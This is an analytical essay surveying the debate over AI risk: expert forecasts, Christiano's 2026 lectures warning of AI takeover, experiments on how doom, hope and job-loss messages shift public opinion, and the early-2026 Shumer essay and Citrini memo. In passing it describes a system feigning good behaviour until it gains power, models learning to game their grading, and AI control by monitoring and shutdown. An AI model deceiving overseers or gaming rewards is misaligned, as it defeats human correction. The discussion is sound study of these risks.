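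Narayanan and Kapoor make the strongest case for the other view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to technologies such as electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organizations. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Hospitals, banks and courts have even more reason to adopt AI slowly, because mistakes there can do serious harm and regulators watch them. Slow adoption gives institutions time to notice problems and adapt.

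They also distinguish intelligence from power. People already control machines far stronger than themselves, and they can limit an AI system's access, monitor it, and shut it off without first giving it perfect values. Their reply to the paperclip maker example is that a system which misread orders so badly would fail at many smaller jobs before anyone trusted it with great power. A system that deliberately behaved well until it had that power would avoid those early failures, which is why people on the agent side worry so much about deception.

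Narayanan and Kapoor expected methods to progress faster than adoption, so the rapid growth in METR's time horizons does not settle the dispute. AI research itself is a harder case for them, because a company can put a new model to work on its successor the day training ends, without waiting for a hospital or court to adopt it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing in 2026 that this was "starting to happen across the industry". It also cites a survey by Field and two colleagues in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked the automation of AI research as a serious or primary risk. If a system can become dangerous inside the company that built it, slow adoption elsewhere offers less protection, and Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends more on how well the company can control its own systems.

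### Stories and imagination

People on each side explain the other side's view psychologically. Skeptics say that worried experts are too influenced by science fiction, and worried experts say that skeptics cannot imagine anything really new.

Severin Field's survey included a small test of the first claim. He gave each expert one of four texts to read. One was a vivid account of the near future from *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and another was an ordinary *WIRED* article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely moved after any of them, and Field found no significant difference between the texts. The text readers found most convincing was an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell that explained the problem of controlling AI. One expert dismissed a text as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". But only 87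 people got that far, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It also cannot show whether a novel or film shaped someone's views years earlier.

If stories had distorted worried people's judgment, their forecasts should have overestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines forecasts by a group of people, three quarters of whom gave more than a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes. Their median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. This counts against the idea that stories distorted their judgment, though accurate forecasts of next year's test scores are weak evidence about whether AI will take over.

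The criticism of the skeptics is better supported on the speed of AI progress. By mid-2025, 38 questions from the persuasion tournament had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. On four measures of AI progress, however, superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7 percent to what happened, compared with 24.6 percent among the experts. The experts were also too cautious, as were the AI researchers in the 2023 survey, who expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals, when it took about three.

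The skeptics in the smaller project expected slow progress, but they could still picture a catastrophe. They spent 80 hours on the subject, could state the other side's case, and gave severe harm a 30 percent chance over a thousand years, though they thought a catastrophe unlikely by 2100. Their error about AI progress probably came less from a failure to imagine disaster than from their rule that the world changes slowly. That rule had worked well for them on other questions.

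Field noticed that the least worried experts also knew the least about research on AI safety, and he suggested that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity. In his sample, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the standard term for the paperclip maker's reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. But the link is weak. The correlation between knowing this term and thinking that people overstate the risk was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety, and Field had recruited most of his safety researchers through a fellowship in that subject. The most worried participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

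Imagery probably matters most early on, when a person decides what AI is like. Someone who pictures a new species will ask how a weaker species could stay in charge, while someone who pictures electricity will ask how long it will take to rewire factories. Each comparison draws on a different history, which makes a different outcome seem normal before anyone has estimated a probability. This would help explain why many hours of debate about the individual steps changed so little.

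### The Hinton Lectures

Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three evenings of public lectures in Toronto from November 9 to 11, 2026, hosted by Geoffrey Hinton. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he began with what he called his most important sentence, that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, and even the American president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

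If the yearly risk stayed the same, Christiano's estimate of 10 percent for the next year would imply about 27 percent over three years. In 2023 he had given 22 percent to a takeover at any time, so he had become considerably more worried. He had worked on these arguments for years, so he probably had not simply heard a better one. In *'Sock puppets'*, the journalist Shivaune Field (2026) reports his concern that companies reward models for high scores and that the models are learning to game the grading. Constantin quotes him on AI companies' work on better algorithms: "they should stop that right now". Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

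The lectures show that two people who know the technology extremely well expected serious danger soon. They are poor evidence of what researchers in general believe. The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* describes the series as meant to bring leading AI safety researchers to the public, and people who choose that field tend to be worried. Christiano's advice to stop did not serve OpenAI's commercial interest, which makes his sincerity easier to believe, but his forecast could still be wrong.

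Christiano's forecast has a deadline, which most p(doom) estimates lack. But one year without an AI takeover would be weak evidence against it. Such a year has a probability of 90 percent on his estimate and 100 percent on LeCun's, so it would be only about 1.1 times as likely if LeCun were right.

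## Experiments on messages of doom, hope and everyday harm

Months of argument barely changed the minds of experts and forecasters who already had firm views on AI risk. Most people have thought about the subject far less, and a single article or video can change their answers within minutes. It is harder to tell whether the change lasts, or whether it leads anyone to support a law or do anything about AI.

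### News about extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to make the public aware of threats to humanity's survival, ran an early test in December 2022. It recruited 500 American and Dutch adults for ten online surveys, in which they read an article or watched a video about the danger of AI. Before and after doing so, they estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

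In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven news items. Yudkowsky's article for TIME produced the largest average rise, 11 percentage points. Items from CNN and CNBC produced about 9 points, while a Fox News article and a second TIME article produced about 4. Yudkowsky's vivid writing may not explain his article's larger effect, because only 50 people saw each item, and the items also differed in length, author and outlet. The group stressed trust, because items from outlets that participants trusted tended to have more effect.

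Neither study had a control group, so some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, as in the "Doomsday" experiment. The researchers also reported that "awareness" rose in 26 to 64 percent of participants in the first study, depending on the item. They counted someone as more aware if they ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction but treated a lower ranking as no effect, so random changes of mind would also have produced apparent gains.

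The answers people gave before seeing anything are more reliable. When asked to name three events that could end humanity, about 7 percent mentioned AI in December 2022 and 12 percent in April 2023. By April, at least 80 percent of respondents knew about ChatGPT, so most of those who knew about it still did not name AI.

### A frightening article and a hopeful one

Johanna Roniger ran a better-controlled experiment for her master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read an article about AI risk. All three articles explained that future systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused or lost control of them. The fear article covered only the dangers, the hope article emphasized promising work to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

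The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9 percent of the fear article's readers gave existential risk the highest rating, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The share who gave it the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. Readers found the fear article less credible than the others, which may have reduced its effect.

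Roniger then asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was higher in all three groups of readers than in the control group. It was highest among people who had read the hope article, but the differences between the three groups were small enough to be due to chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reading about AI risk increases support for regulation, but only weak evidence that hope increases it more than fear does.

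The hope article's small lead does not seem to have come from hopeful feelings. Its readers thought regulation was more likely to work and found the article more believable, and across the sample, people who felt more afraid supported regulation more. By contrast, the fear article raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to want one. This makes sense, because someone who has just read that safety work is going well has less reason to want a pause.

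Readers of the fear and hope articles were also slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look up more information or start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months, but nobody checked whether they did.

Roniger listed the study's faults herself, including that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests and nothing is really going on, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5 percent standard is

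1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

A reader pointed out that with only one article for each emotion, some other feature of the text could explain the results. Roniger agreed that the articles differed in other ways, though she had written them all herself to keep them comparable. She had also asked participants what they felt and used their answers in her analysis. But she couldn't assign those feelings, and someone already worried about AI would probably both feel more fear while reading and support more regulation, whatever the article said.

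### Ten arguments and a decoy

AI Impacts, which ran the large survey of AI experts, also tested arguments on the public. Its *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of Americans, the largest with about 500 participants. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity's extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, rated how compelling it was, and then gave their estimate again.

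The arguments had little effect. In the main poll, 20 percent of participants raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent left it unchanged. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points, much smaller than the rises news items produced in the Existential Risk Observatory's studies.

One of the eleven texts was a decoy. The researchers introduced it like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It did little to raise participants' estimates, yet they rated it the third most compelling. How convincing people rate an argument is therefore a poor guide to its quality, and perhaps to its effect. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but lowered their estimate from 26 percent to zero.

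The argument from expert opinion did worst of all, although people who warn about AI use it constantly. It told participants that experts gave human extinction a substantial probability, such as 5 percent. A reader suggested that this number pulled people's estimates down, since the average participant had started at 24 percent and the median at 11. For example, someone who starts at 24 percent and moves a tenth of the way toward the experts' figure ends at

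24 − 0.1 × (24 − 5) = 22.1 percent

Such a person has learned that experts worry less, and has adjusted slightly. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific agreement raised support for AI, so people do sometimes follow experts. The extinction statement of 2023 gave no probability, so it avoided the problem of showing worried readers that experts worry less than they do.

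The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as events moving too fast or people acquiring catastrophic tools. Arguments about AI as a second species or a rival with its own goals ranked lower. But only about 45 people read each argument, so the order might well be different in another poll. The researchers called their work "small and scrappy" and said they had not checked it carefully for errors.

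In the first round, the researchers printed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The sample was very small, but people who follow a public debate usually hear replies, so experiments with one-sided texts may exaggerate how much a warning changes opinion outside a survey.

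### Benefits and everyday harms

Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen of Georgia State University ran a much larger experiment in May 2024 and published it in *Science Communication* in 2025. They recruited 3,165 Americans to match the census on age, gender, education, region and race. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI, and two groups then each read a mock news article of just over 400 words. One article promised better diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets and personalized teaching. The other covered the same subjects but warned of errors, surveillance, unfeeling robots and students who no longer learn to write. Participants answered on seven-point scales, and the table shows the difference between each of these two groups' averages and the control group's.

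| What people rated | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Whether benefits outweigh risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Whether scientists should understand all problems before releasing more AI | No clear change | +0.31 |

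The second and third rows have identical figures in the journal article, which could be a coincidence or a mistake. Either way, the risks article had at least twice the effect of the benefits article on the first three outcomes. It changed people's opinions even though it was about ordinary harms, not extinction.

Bad news may be more persuasive than good news, but the study used only one article of each kind, so the warning may have been more persuasive because it was better written or less familiar. The researchers also removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they could not do the same in the control group, which had no article to read. If hasty people tend to have different opinions about AI, the groups were no longer quite comparable.

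Much shorter messages have had much smaller effects. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, published in 2021, tested a single sentence on Americans. Some read that AI would bring progress, and others that it "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 59 percent in the first group, 55 percent in the second and 58 percent among people who read neither sentence. Some participants also saw vivid pictures of menacing film robots. The pictures made no difference, perhaps because people have seen these robots many times and know that they are fictional.

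Promises of benefits can sometimes weaken support for regulation, though Palm and her colleagues did not find this. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages about AI's effects on the environment on 2,142 Americans. Those who read the positive message became more optimistic, wanted less regulation and were more willing to subsidize AI. The two experiments used different texts and questions, so a promise about the environment may weaken support for regulation even if a general promise of better lives does not.

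### Eighteen messages in competition

Campaigners usually need to choose among several messages, so Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages against each other. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They wanted to learn which would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

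The method is called maximum difference scaling. Each participant saw four randomly chosen messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and did this 15 times. Over the whole survey, each message appeared about 3,500 times. In the simplest version of the scoring,

score = (times picked as most − times picked as least) / times shown

A message that appeared 1,000 times and was the favorite 400 times and the least favorite 150 times would score 0.25. Unlike a rating scale, the method forces people to choose. It also avoids the problem that some people generally give higher ratings than others.

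However, the scores are only relative. Participants chose one favorite and one least favorite on every screen, so the scores balance around zero, and some messages must score below zero even if all 18 are persuasive. Participants could make the same choices if a message about jobs would get 30 out of 100 people to sign a petition and a message about extinction would get 20, or if the numbers were 3 and 2. The survey also had no control group that saw no messages, and it did not offer anyone a petition to sign.

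Jobs ranked first among the themes and children second. The three messages about children scored more consistently than those on any other theme. Existential risk ranked last overall and was worst or second-worst in most demographic groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. One message that told a vivid personal story, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", was unpopular enough to lower the score of the whole mental health theme.

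Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. Their test supports only the narrower conclusion that these three messages about extinction were less compelling than most of the others. It also did not measure anxiety about death, so it cannot show that terror management theory explains the result. In Roniger's experiment, people who read an article about catastrophic risk supported regulation more than the control group did. Both results can be true, because a message can increase support and still be less compelling than the alternatives.

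Jobs were the winning theme, and participants in Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups cared a lot about them, but they rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics. They often thought they were responsible for retraining or protecting their position themselves. A message about jobs may therefore interest people without getting them to contact a representative.

Trippenbach and colleagues say openly that the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations carried out this work to mobilize the public. They are worried about extinction, so they had no obvious wish to see messages on that theme do worse than the others. But they used the test to confirm an argument for talking about something else, and they chose the wording of every message. A test by an independent group, with perhaps ten messages on each theme, would provide stronger evidence.

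### An evening at Harvard

A live event gives a speaker much more time than a short message does. On March 11, 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares argue that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, the case he and Yudkowsky had made in their book. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. The audience asked questions for another 13. Eighty-nine people answered the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

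They chose from seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40 to 60 percent range to the 60 to 80 percent range. This looks like a jump of 20 points, but the average rose by only about 6, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed in the same range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also divides the audience by how much they said they already knew about the subject:

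| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The drop among experts came from two people, so it means little. The pattern in the other rows is plausible, since people who have already heard an argument have less to learn from it. But the survey asked about familiarity only after the event, so some people who found the talk eye-opening may have decided they had known little beforehand. That would create part of the pattern.

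The same people answered both surveys, so self-selection does not explain the rise, but it does limit who the result applies to. People who attend a talk with this title are unusually interested in the subject, and the same talk might have had no effect, or a larger one, on a random group of Americans. About half the audience did not complete both surveys, and people who disliked the talk may have been less likely to fill in the second.

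The study had no control group, such as one that heard a talk on another subject or a debate in which Soares's opponent had equal time. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the 6-point rise came from the arguments and how much from social pressure in a room where a speaker had just spent an hour warning of extinction. Soares also co-wrote the paper about the effect of his own talk. He and Kestin acknowledged the self-selection and the social pressure.

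Estimates rose even though Kestin raised counterarguments, whereas they fell in AI Impacts' first round. One likely reason is that Soares could reply. A reader of the AI Impacts polls had proposed testing this by printing a response after each counterargument. If this explanation is correct, the result of a debate depends partly on who replies last.

### Perceived risk, support for a law and action

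People usually think AI is more dangerous after reading or hearing a warning about it. This happened in nearly all of these studies and among people who read Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about existential risk. The "Doomsday" articles also made readers more negative about AI's effect on society. The average rise in estimated probabilities ranged from about 1 to 11 points, and the largest rises came from studies without a control group.

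None of the studies followed up with participants weeks later. The Existential Risk Observatory noted that about half of such effects persisted in earlier research, which would reduce its rise of 6.8 points to about 3.4. That figure is a guess based on research into other topics. People hear about AI constantly, so later news could wipe out the effect of one article or reinforce it.

Thinking that a danger is real is different from supporting a law against it. Price's rule, which compares the expected loss p × L with the cost C of a precaution, takes for granted that the precaution works. If a law removes only a fraction r of the risk, it is worth its cost on average when

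p × r × L > C

Few people do this calculation, but it shows that the law's value to them also depends on how much of the risk they think it would remove. A message that raises someone's estimate of the risk from 10 to 15 percent makes the law 1.5 times as valuable, while one that convinces them the law would remove 15 percent of the risk instead of 5 makes it three times as valuable. This would explain why Roniger's hopeful readers, who saw less danger than the frightened ones, supported regulation at least as much. In Palm's experiment, the risks article changed people's view of AI's effects by 0.80 points and the importance they gave to regulation by only 0.21.

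Two experiments on other subjects found a similar gap. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Americans write a story with an AI system about how an event would affect their own lives, while other participants read an expert-written story on the same subject. The event in the first experiment was a 14-month delay to a specialist appointment, caused by cuts to medical training. In the second, it was an attack on satellites by hackers.

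The researchers measured the difference in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The personal stories made the problem feel closer than the expert-written ones did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. But they raised support for policies by 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for satellites. Part of this gap may come from the researchers using a longer and more sensitive set of questions for satellites. Still, making a danger feel personal did not reliably change what people wanted the government to do. The effects were generally larger among people who knew less about the subject, as at Harvard.

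Someone can fear AI and support strict laws but still do nothing, without being inconsistent, because signing a petition or calling a representative takes time and one person's effort rarely changes the outcome. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), American parents received letters about climate change that appeared to come from the future. The letters increased parents' empathy with people living in 2050 but had no detectable effect on donations or support for climate policy.

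None of the experiments on AI messages measured any action beyond answering questions. The closest substitute is data on what people search for online. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the extinction statement came out in May 2023, while searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero. Regulation searches rose clearly only in late August 2025, after news reports about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Other news could have contributed to the rise, and a search takes much less effort than a call to Congress, but people made these searches without a researcher prompting them.

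## Stories of mass unemployment and economic collapse in early 2026

A sudden AI upheaval could ruin many lives without killing anyone. In the best-known stories about this, AI does office work so cheaply that companies stop paying people to do it. When researchers let Americans name their own fears about AI, respondents mentioned reduced employment far more often than loss of control. In February 2026, two such stories reached tens of millions of screens, and some journalists partly blamed one of them for a fall in share prices.

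### Half of entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He described a scenario in which cancer is cured, the economy grows 10 percent a year, the budget is balanced, and a fifth of people don't have jobs.

The American labor force has about 170 million people, and about 4.3 percent of them were unemployed in early 2026. Unemployment of 10 percent would mean almost 10 million more people out of work, and 20 percent would mean about 27 million more.

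The article's most sudden scenario came from the journalists, who described business leaders noticing the savings "almost overnight" and replacing workers en masse before the public realized what was happening. They listed recent layoffs at Microsoft, Walmart and CrowdStrike as early signs, but quoted only CrowdStrike citing AI as a reason.

Amodei's deadline runs to 2030, so nobody can yet say he was wrong, but his own account has changed. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in May, in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, that Amodei was now "changing the narrative".

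### *Something Big Is Happening*

On February 9, 2026, Matt Shumer, who runs a startup that sells AI writing software, posted an essay on the social network X. *Something Big Is Happening*, an online summary of the essay by SeanZoR (2026), gives a count of 39.7 million views by the next day. Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* gives a reported total of more than 80 million. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, which means far fewer people will have read the essay to the end.

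In *Something big is happening in AI*, a shorter version for Fortune, Shumer (2026) asked readers to remember February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed eccentric. About three weeks later, everyday life had changed. Shumer thought AI was in the same "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid.

The comparison with Covid is effective because people tend to underestimate compounding growth, and nearly every adult remembers the spring of 2020. But Shumer chose a case in which the alarm turned out to be right. In 2005 a United Nations official warned that bird flu could kill as many as 150 million people. No bird flu pandemic followed, and few people remember that warning as clearly as they remember Covid.

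Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, pointed out another difference. The virus spread regardless of what institutions did, while AI has to get past purchasing departments, regulators and liability rules. Shumer partly accepted this, writing that AI capable of massive disruption could exist by the end of 2026 but that the effects would take some time to work through the economy.

Most of Shumer's evidence came from his own work. He would describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and come back to a finished product. The AI wrote tens of thousands of lines of code, then opened the app, clicked through it and fixed its mistakes. Shumer also quoted the managing partner of a large law firm, who compared AI to having a team of associates available instantly.

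Pavón objected that this evidence was "almost entirely personal", but the longer version of the essay also cited METR's time horizons. According to SeanZoR, Shumer extended that trend to predict AI that could work independently for days within a year. METR's figure of 27 hours in November 2026 is more than three working days of human effort, so the forecast held up well.

Shumer's claim that lawyers, accountants and doctors would soon have the same experience as programmers has weaker support. Automatic checks of code help companies train AI to program, but a mistake in a contract may go unnoticed for years. In a reply to Shumer, *Something big is happening in AI*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agreed that AI can finish complex tasks at record speed but called his essay's tone and other conclusions irresponsible.

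Shumer also made Amodei's prediction sound more certain. Amodei had said that AI *could* eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Shumer wrote that Amodei had predicted it *would*, and added that many people in the industry thought Amodei was being conservative.

Yet much of the essay is practical advice. Shumer told readers to practice with AI for an hour a day, build up savings and be careful about new debt. He also said they could now create the app or write the book they had been putting off.

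### A memo from June 2028

On Sunday, February 22, 2026, a small investment research firm published Citrini Research's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026). Its founder, James van Geelen, had developed the idea with an investor, Alap Shah. They presented it as a memo to investors dated June 30, 2028, and called it "a scenario, not a prediction" near the top. In the story, American unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38 percent from its peak. AI has not failed or rebelled. It has worked as well as investors hoped, and this causes the crisis:

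1. AI agents that write code allow companies to build their own software, or to threaten to, so software suppliers have to cut their prices.
2. The suppliers lay off staff and spend the savings on AI. Their customers do the same, and then need fewer software licenses because they have fewer employees.
3. AI shopping agents compare every price, which ruins businesses that depend on habit or inconvenience, such as delivery apps.
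4. Well-paid workers lose their jobs and spend less. Companies with falling sales buy more AI to protect their profits, and lay off more people.
5. Software companies default on their loans, the losses spread to life insurers, and people with excellent credit records struggle to pay their mortgages.

Van Geelen filled the story with real company names and invented news headlines. In it, a friend goes from earning $180,000 a year as a product manager to earning $45,000 driving for Uber. Because the story is written as history, readers follow how the crash happened and can easily forget to ask how likely it was.

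The memo describes the cycle of layoffs and falling sales as a loop "with no natural brake". Whether that is true depends on how large each round of layoffs is compared with the one before. If every round is r times the size of the last, and r is less than 1, then

total layoffs = first round × 1 / (1 − r)

If each round of the loop is r times the size of the one before, all the rounds together add up to twice the first round at r = 0.5 and ten times at r = 0.9. The total grows without limit only if r is 1 or more. Citrini Research did not estimate r, and its story would be just as easy to follow whether the true value was 0.5 or 1.1.

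### The fall in share prices on February 23

The S&P 500 fell 1 percent and the Dow Jones Industrial Average 1.7 percent on the Monday after the memo came out, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026). Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

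Investors had plenty of other news that day. The Supreme Court had struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs on Friday, and on Saturday he had announced a new global tariff of 15 percent. Individual companies had news of their own, as Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* and Wealth Professional's *Stocks discover there is no “Liberation Day” from tariffs or AI risk* reported:

| Company | Fall | Other news |
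|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13.1% | Anthropic's Claude could help modernize programs in COBOL, an old computer language |
| CrowdStrike | Nearly 10% | Anthropic had a new tool that finds security flaws in software |
| KKR | 8.9% | Blue Owl, another investment firm, had restricted withdrawals |

The memo's story does not involve IBM or CrowdStrike. The Dow weights companies by share price, so IBM's fall of almost $34 a share took roughly 200 points off the index, about a quarter of its loss.

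Most of the evidence that the memo affected the market comes from traders' comments. Wealth Professional cites a CNBC report that people on trading floors named it as a factor. In CBS News' *Dow slides nearly 800 points as AI and tariff risks rattle investors*, a market analyst blamed AI worries more than tariffs, but the article does not mention the memo.

Those worries were also older than the memo. Choe (2026) reported in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* that the S&P 500 fell 1.6 percent on February 12, ten days before the memo came out, as investors sold shares in companies that AI might hurt. That fall was larger than the one on February 23. Van Geelen said he had written the memo in response to share price moves earlier that year. He chose businesses that investors were already nervous about, so it is hard to test the memo's effect by comparing companies he named with companies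 he didn't.

Even if the memo caused the whole fall, few investors can have believed it. A drop of 38 percent from the story's peak of about 8,000 would leave the S&P 500 near 4,960, which is 28 percent below its level on the Friday before the memo. If investors became more inclined to expect such a crash, and nothing else changed, a 1 percent fall implies that they raised its probability by about

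1% / 28% ≈ 3.6 percentage points

Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which he said had sent thousands of Americans into a panic. He thought both stories had reached people who were already uneasy. But the media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated the 1938 panic. Journalists may have similarly overstated the memo's effect, because a frightening story is a more memorable explanation for a bad day on the stock market than a tariff dispute. Van Geelen called the memo a starting point for investors who were already worried, according to Oninvest. The memo probably contributed to the fall, but nobody has shown how much.

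Fear can damage an economy even when the story behind it is wrong. Fortune (2026) reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that a 10 percent fall in share prices, if it lasted through the second quarter, would cut US economic growth by about half a percentage point. At that rate, a 1 percent fall would cut growth by only about 0.05 points.

### Economists' objections and the authors' replies

Many economists accepted that AI could ruin some businesses but doubted that this would cause a recession. Tyler Cowen said very little of the memo rested on sound macroeconomics, according to The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026).

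In an example from the memo, a company that spends $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI switches to $70 million and $20 million. Of the $30 million its workers lose, $15 million goes to AI suppliers and the rest goes to shareholders as profit or to customers as lower prices. Krugman argued that people who gain from lower prices will spend more on other things. But shareholders and AI companies may spend less of each extra dollar than workers would have. If workers spend 90 cents of each dollar and the people who gain spend 60 cents, workers cut their spending by $27 million and total spending falls by a third of that, or $9 million.

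The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) also argued, on accounting grounds, that if an economy's measured output rises, consumers, businesses, governments or foreigners must be buying more of it. This counts against the memo's idea of "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. The argument does not rule out the memo's recession, because output is falling by that point in the story.

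Krugman saw one way for AI to cause a recession. If the people and companies who lost out had large debts, they might have to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs, though he knew of no evidence for this. But the memo's second half is about debt, so the disagreement is mainly about whether software loans and mortgages are risky enough to start a crisis. Five days after the memo was published, van Geelen said on a Bloomberg podcast that his firm did not specialize in private credit and that he expected any losses there to stay contained, according to StationLM's *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026).

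Critics also thought the changes in the story happened too fast. Citadel Securities cited surveys in which daily use of AI at work was stable, and argued that AI which improves itself will not necessarily spread through the economy as quickly as it improves. The economist Anil Kashyap, quoted in the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*, asked people in large organizations to consider whether their employer could change that quickly.

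Van Geelen agreed that the memo's timeline was too short and suggested 5 to 15 years. But he replied that counting users does not measure how much AI does for each of them. Spellcheckers spread quickly because software companies added them to programs people already had. AI can reach workers in the same way, without their choosing it, but a manager still has to decide to eliminate a job.

The two sides disagreed about where costs were heading. Citadel Securities expected that if companies rushed to replace workers, the price of computing would rise until people were cheaper for some tasks. Van Geelen said the cost of having AI do a given task had fallen by a factor of 10 to 30 in a year. Both can happen at once, and the outcome depends on whether companies build computing capacity faster than demand grows.

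Citadel Securities and Van Geelen also read the same job figures differently. Citadel Securities noted that advertisements for software engineers had risen 11 percent in a year. Van Geelen answered that these include jobs for engineers who build AI. The total does not show this shift toward AI work, but those engineers are still employed.

Citadel Securities expected democratic governments to respond to mass unemployment with spending and regulation, whereas in the memo Congress argues while the crisis grows. Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026) reports that Shah wanted a tax on windfall gains from AI to cushion job losses, so he also thought governments could reduce the harm if they acted.

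Van Geelen gave the scenario a probability of perhaps 10 to 15 percent and said his own expectations were closer to his critics'. According to Oninvest, his firm's model portfolio was not set up for a financial crisis. He told the podcast's hosts that he would not have named individual companies if he had known the memo would get 30 million views.

A prediction market soon let people bet on the "Citrini scenario" and put its chance at 11.6 percent. The bet paid out if any three of five things happened, including unemployment above 10 percent and a fall of more than 30 percent in the S&P 500. None of the conditions mentioned AI, so an ordinary financial crisis could have triggered a payout. The market's odds are therefore weaker support for van Geelen's figure than they appear.

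### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence on actual employment comes from the payroll company ADP, whose records cover millions of American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used these records up to June 2026 and found no sign of job losses across the whole economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

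The 19 percent is a difference between two groups, so it does not mean that a fifth of these young workers lost their jobs. If employment in both groups started at 100 and grew to 110 in less exposed occupations, a 19 percent gap would put employment in exposed occupations at about 89, a fall of 11 percent.

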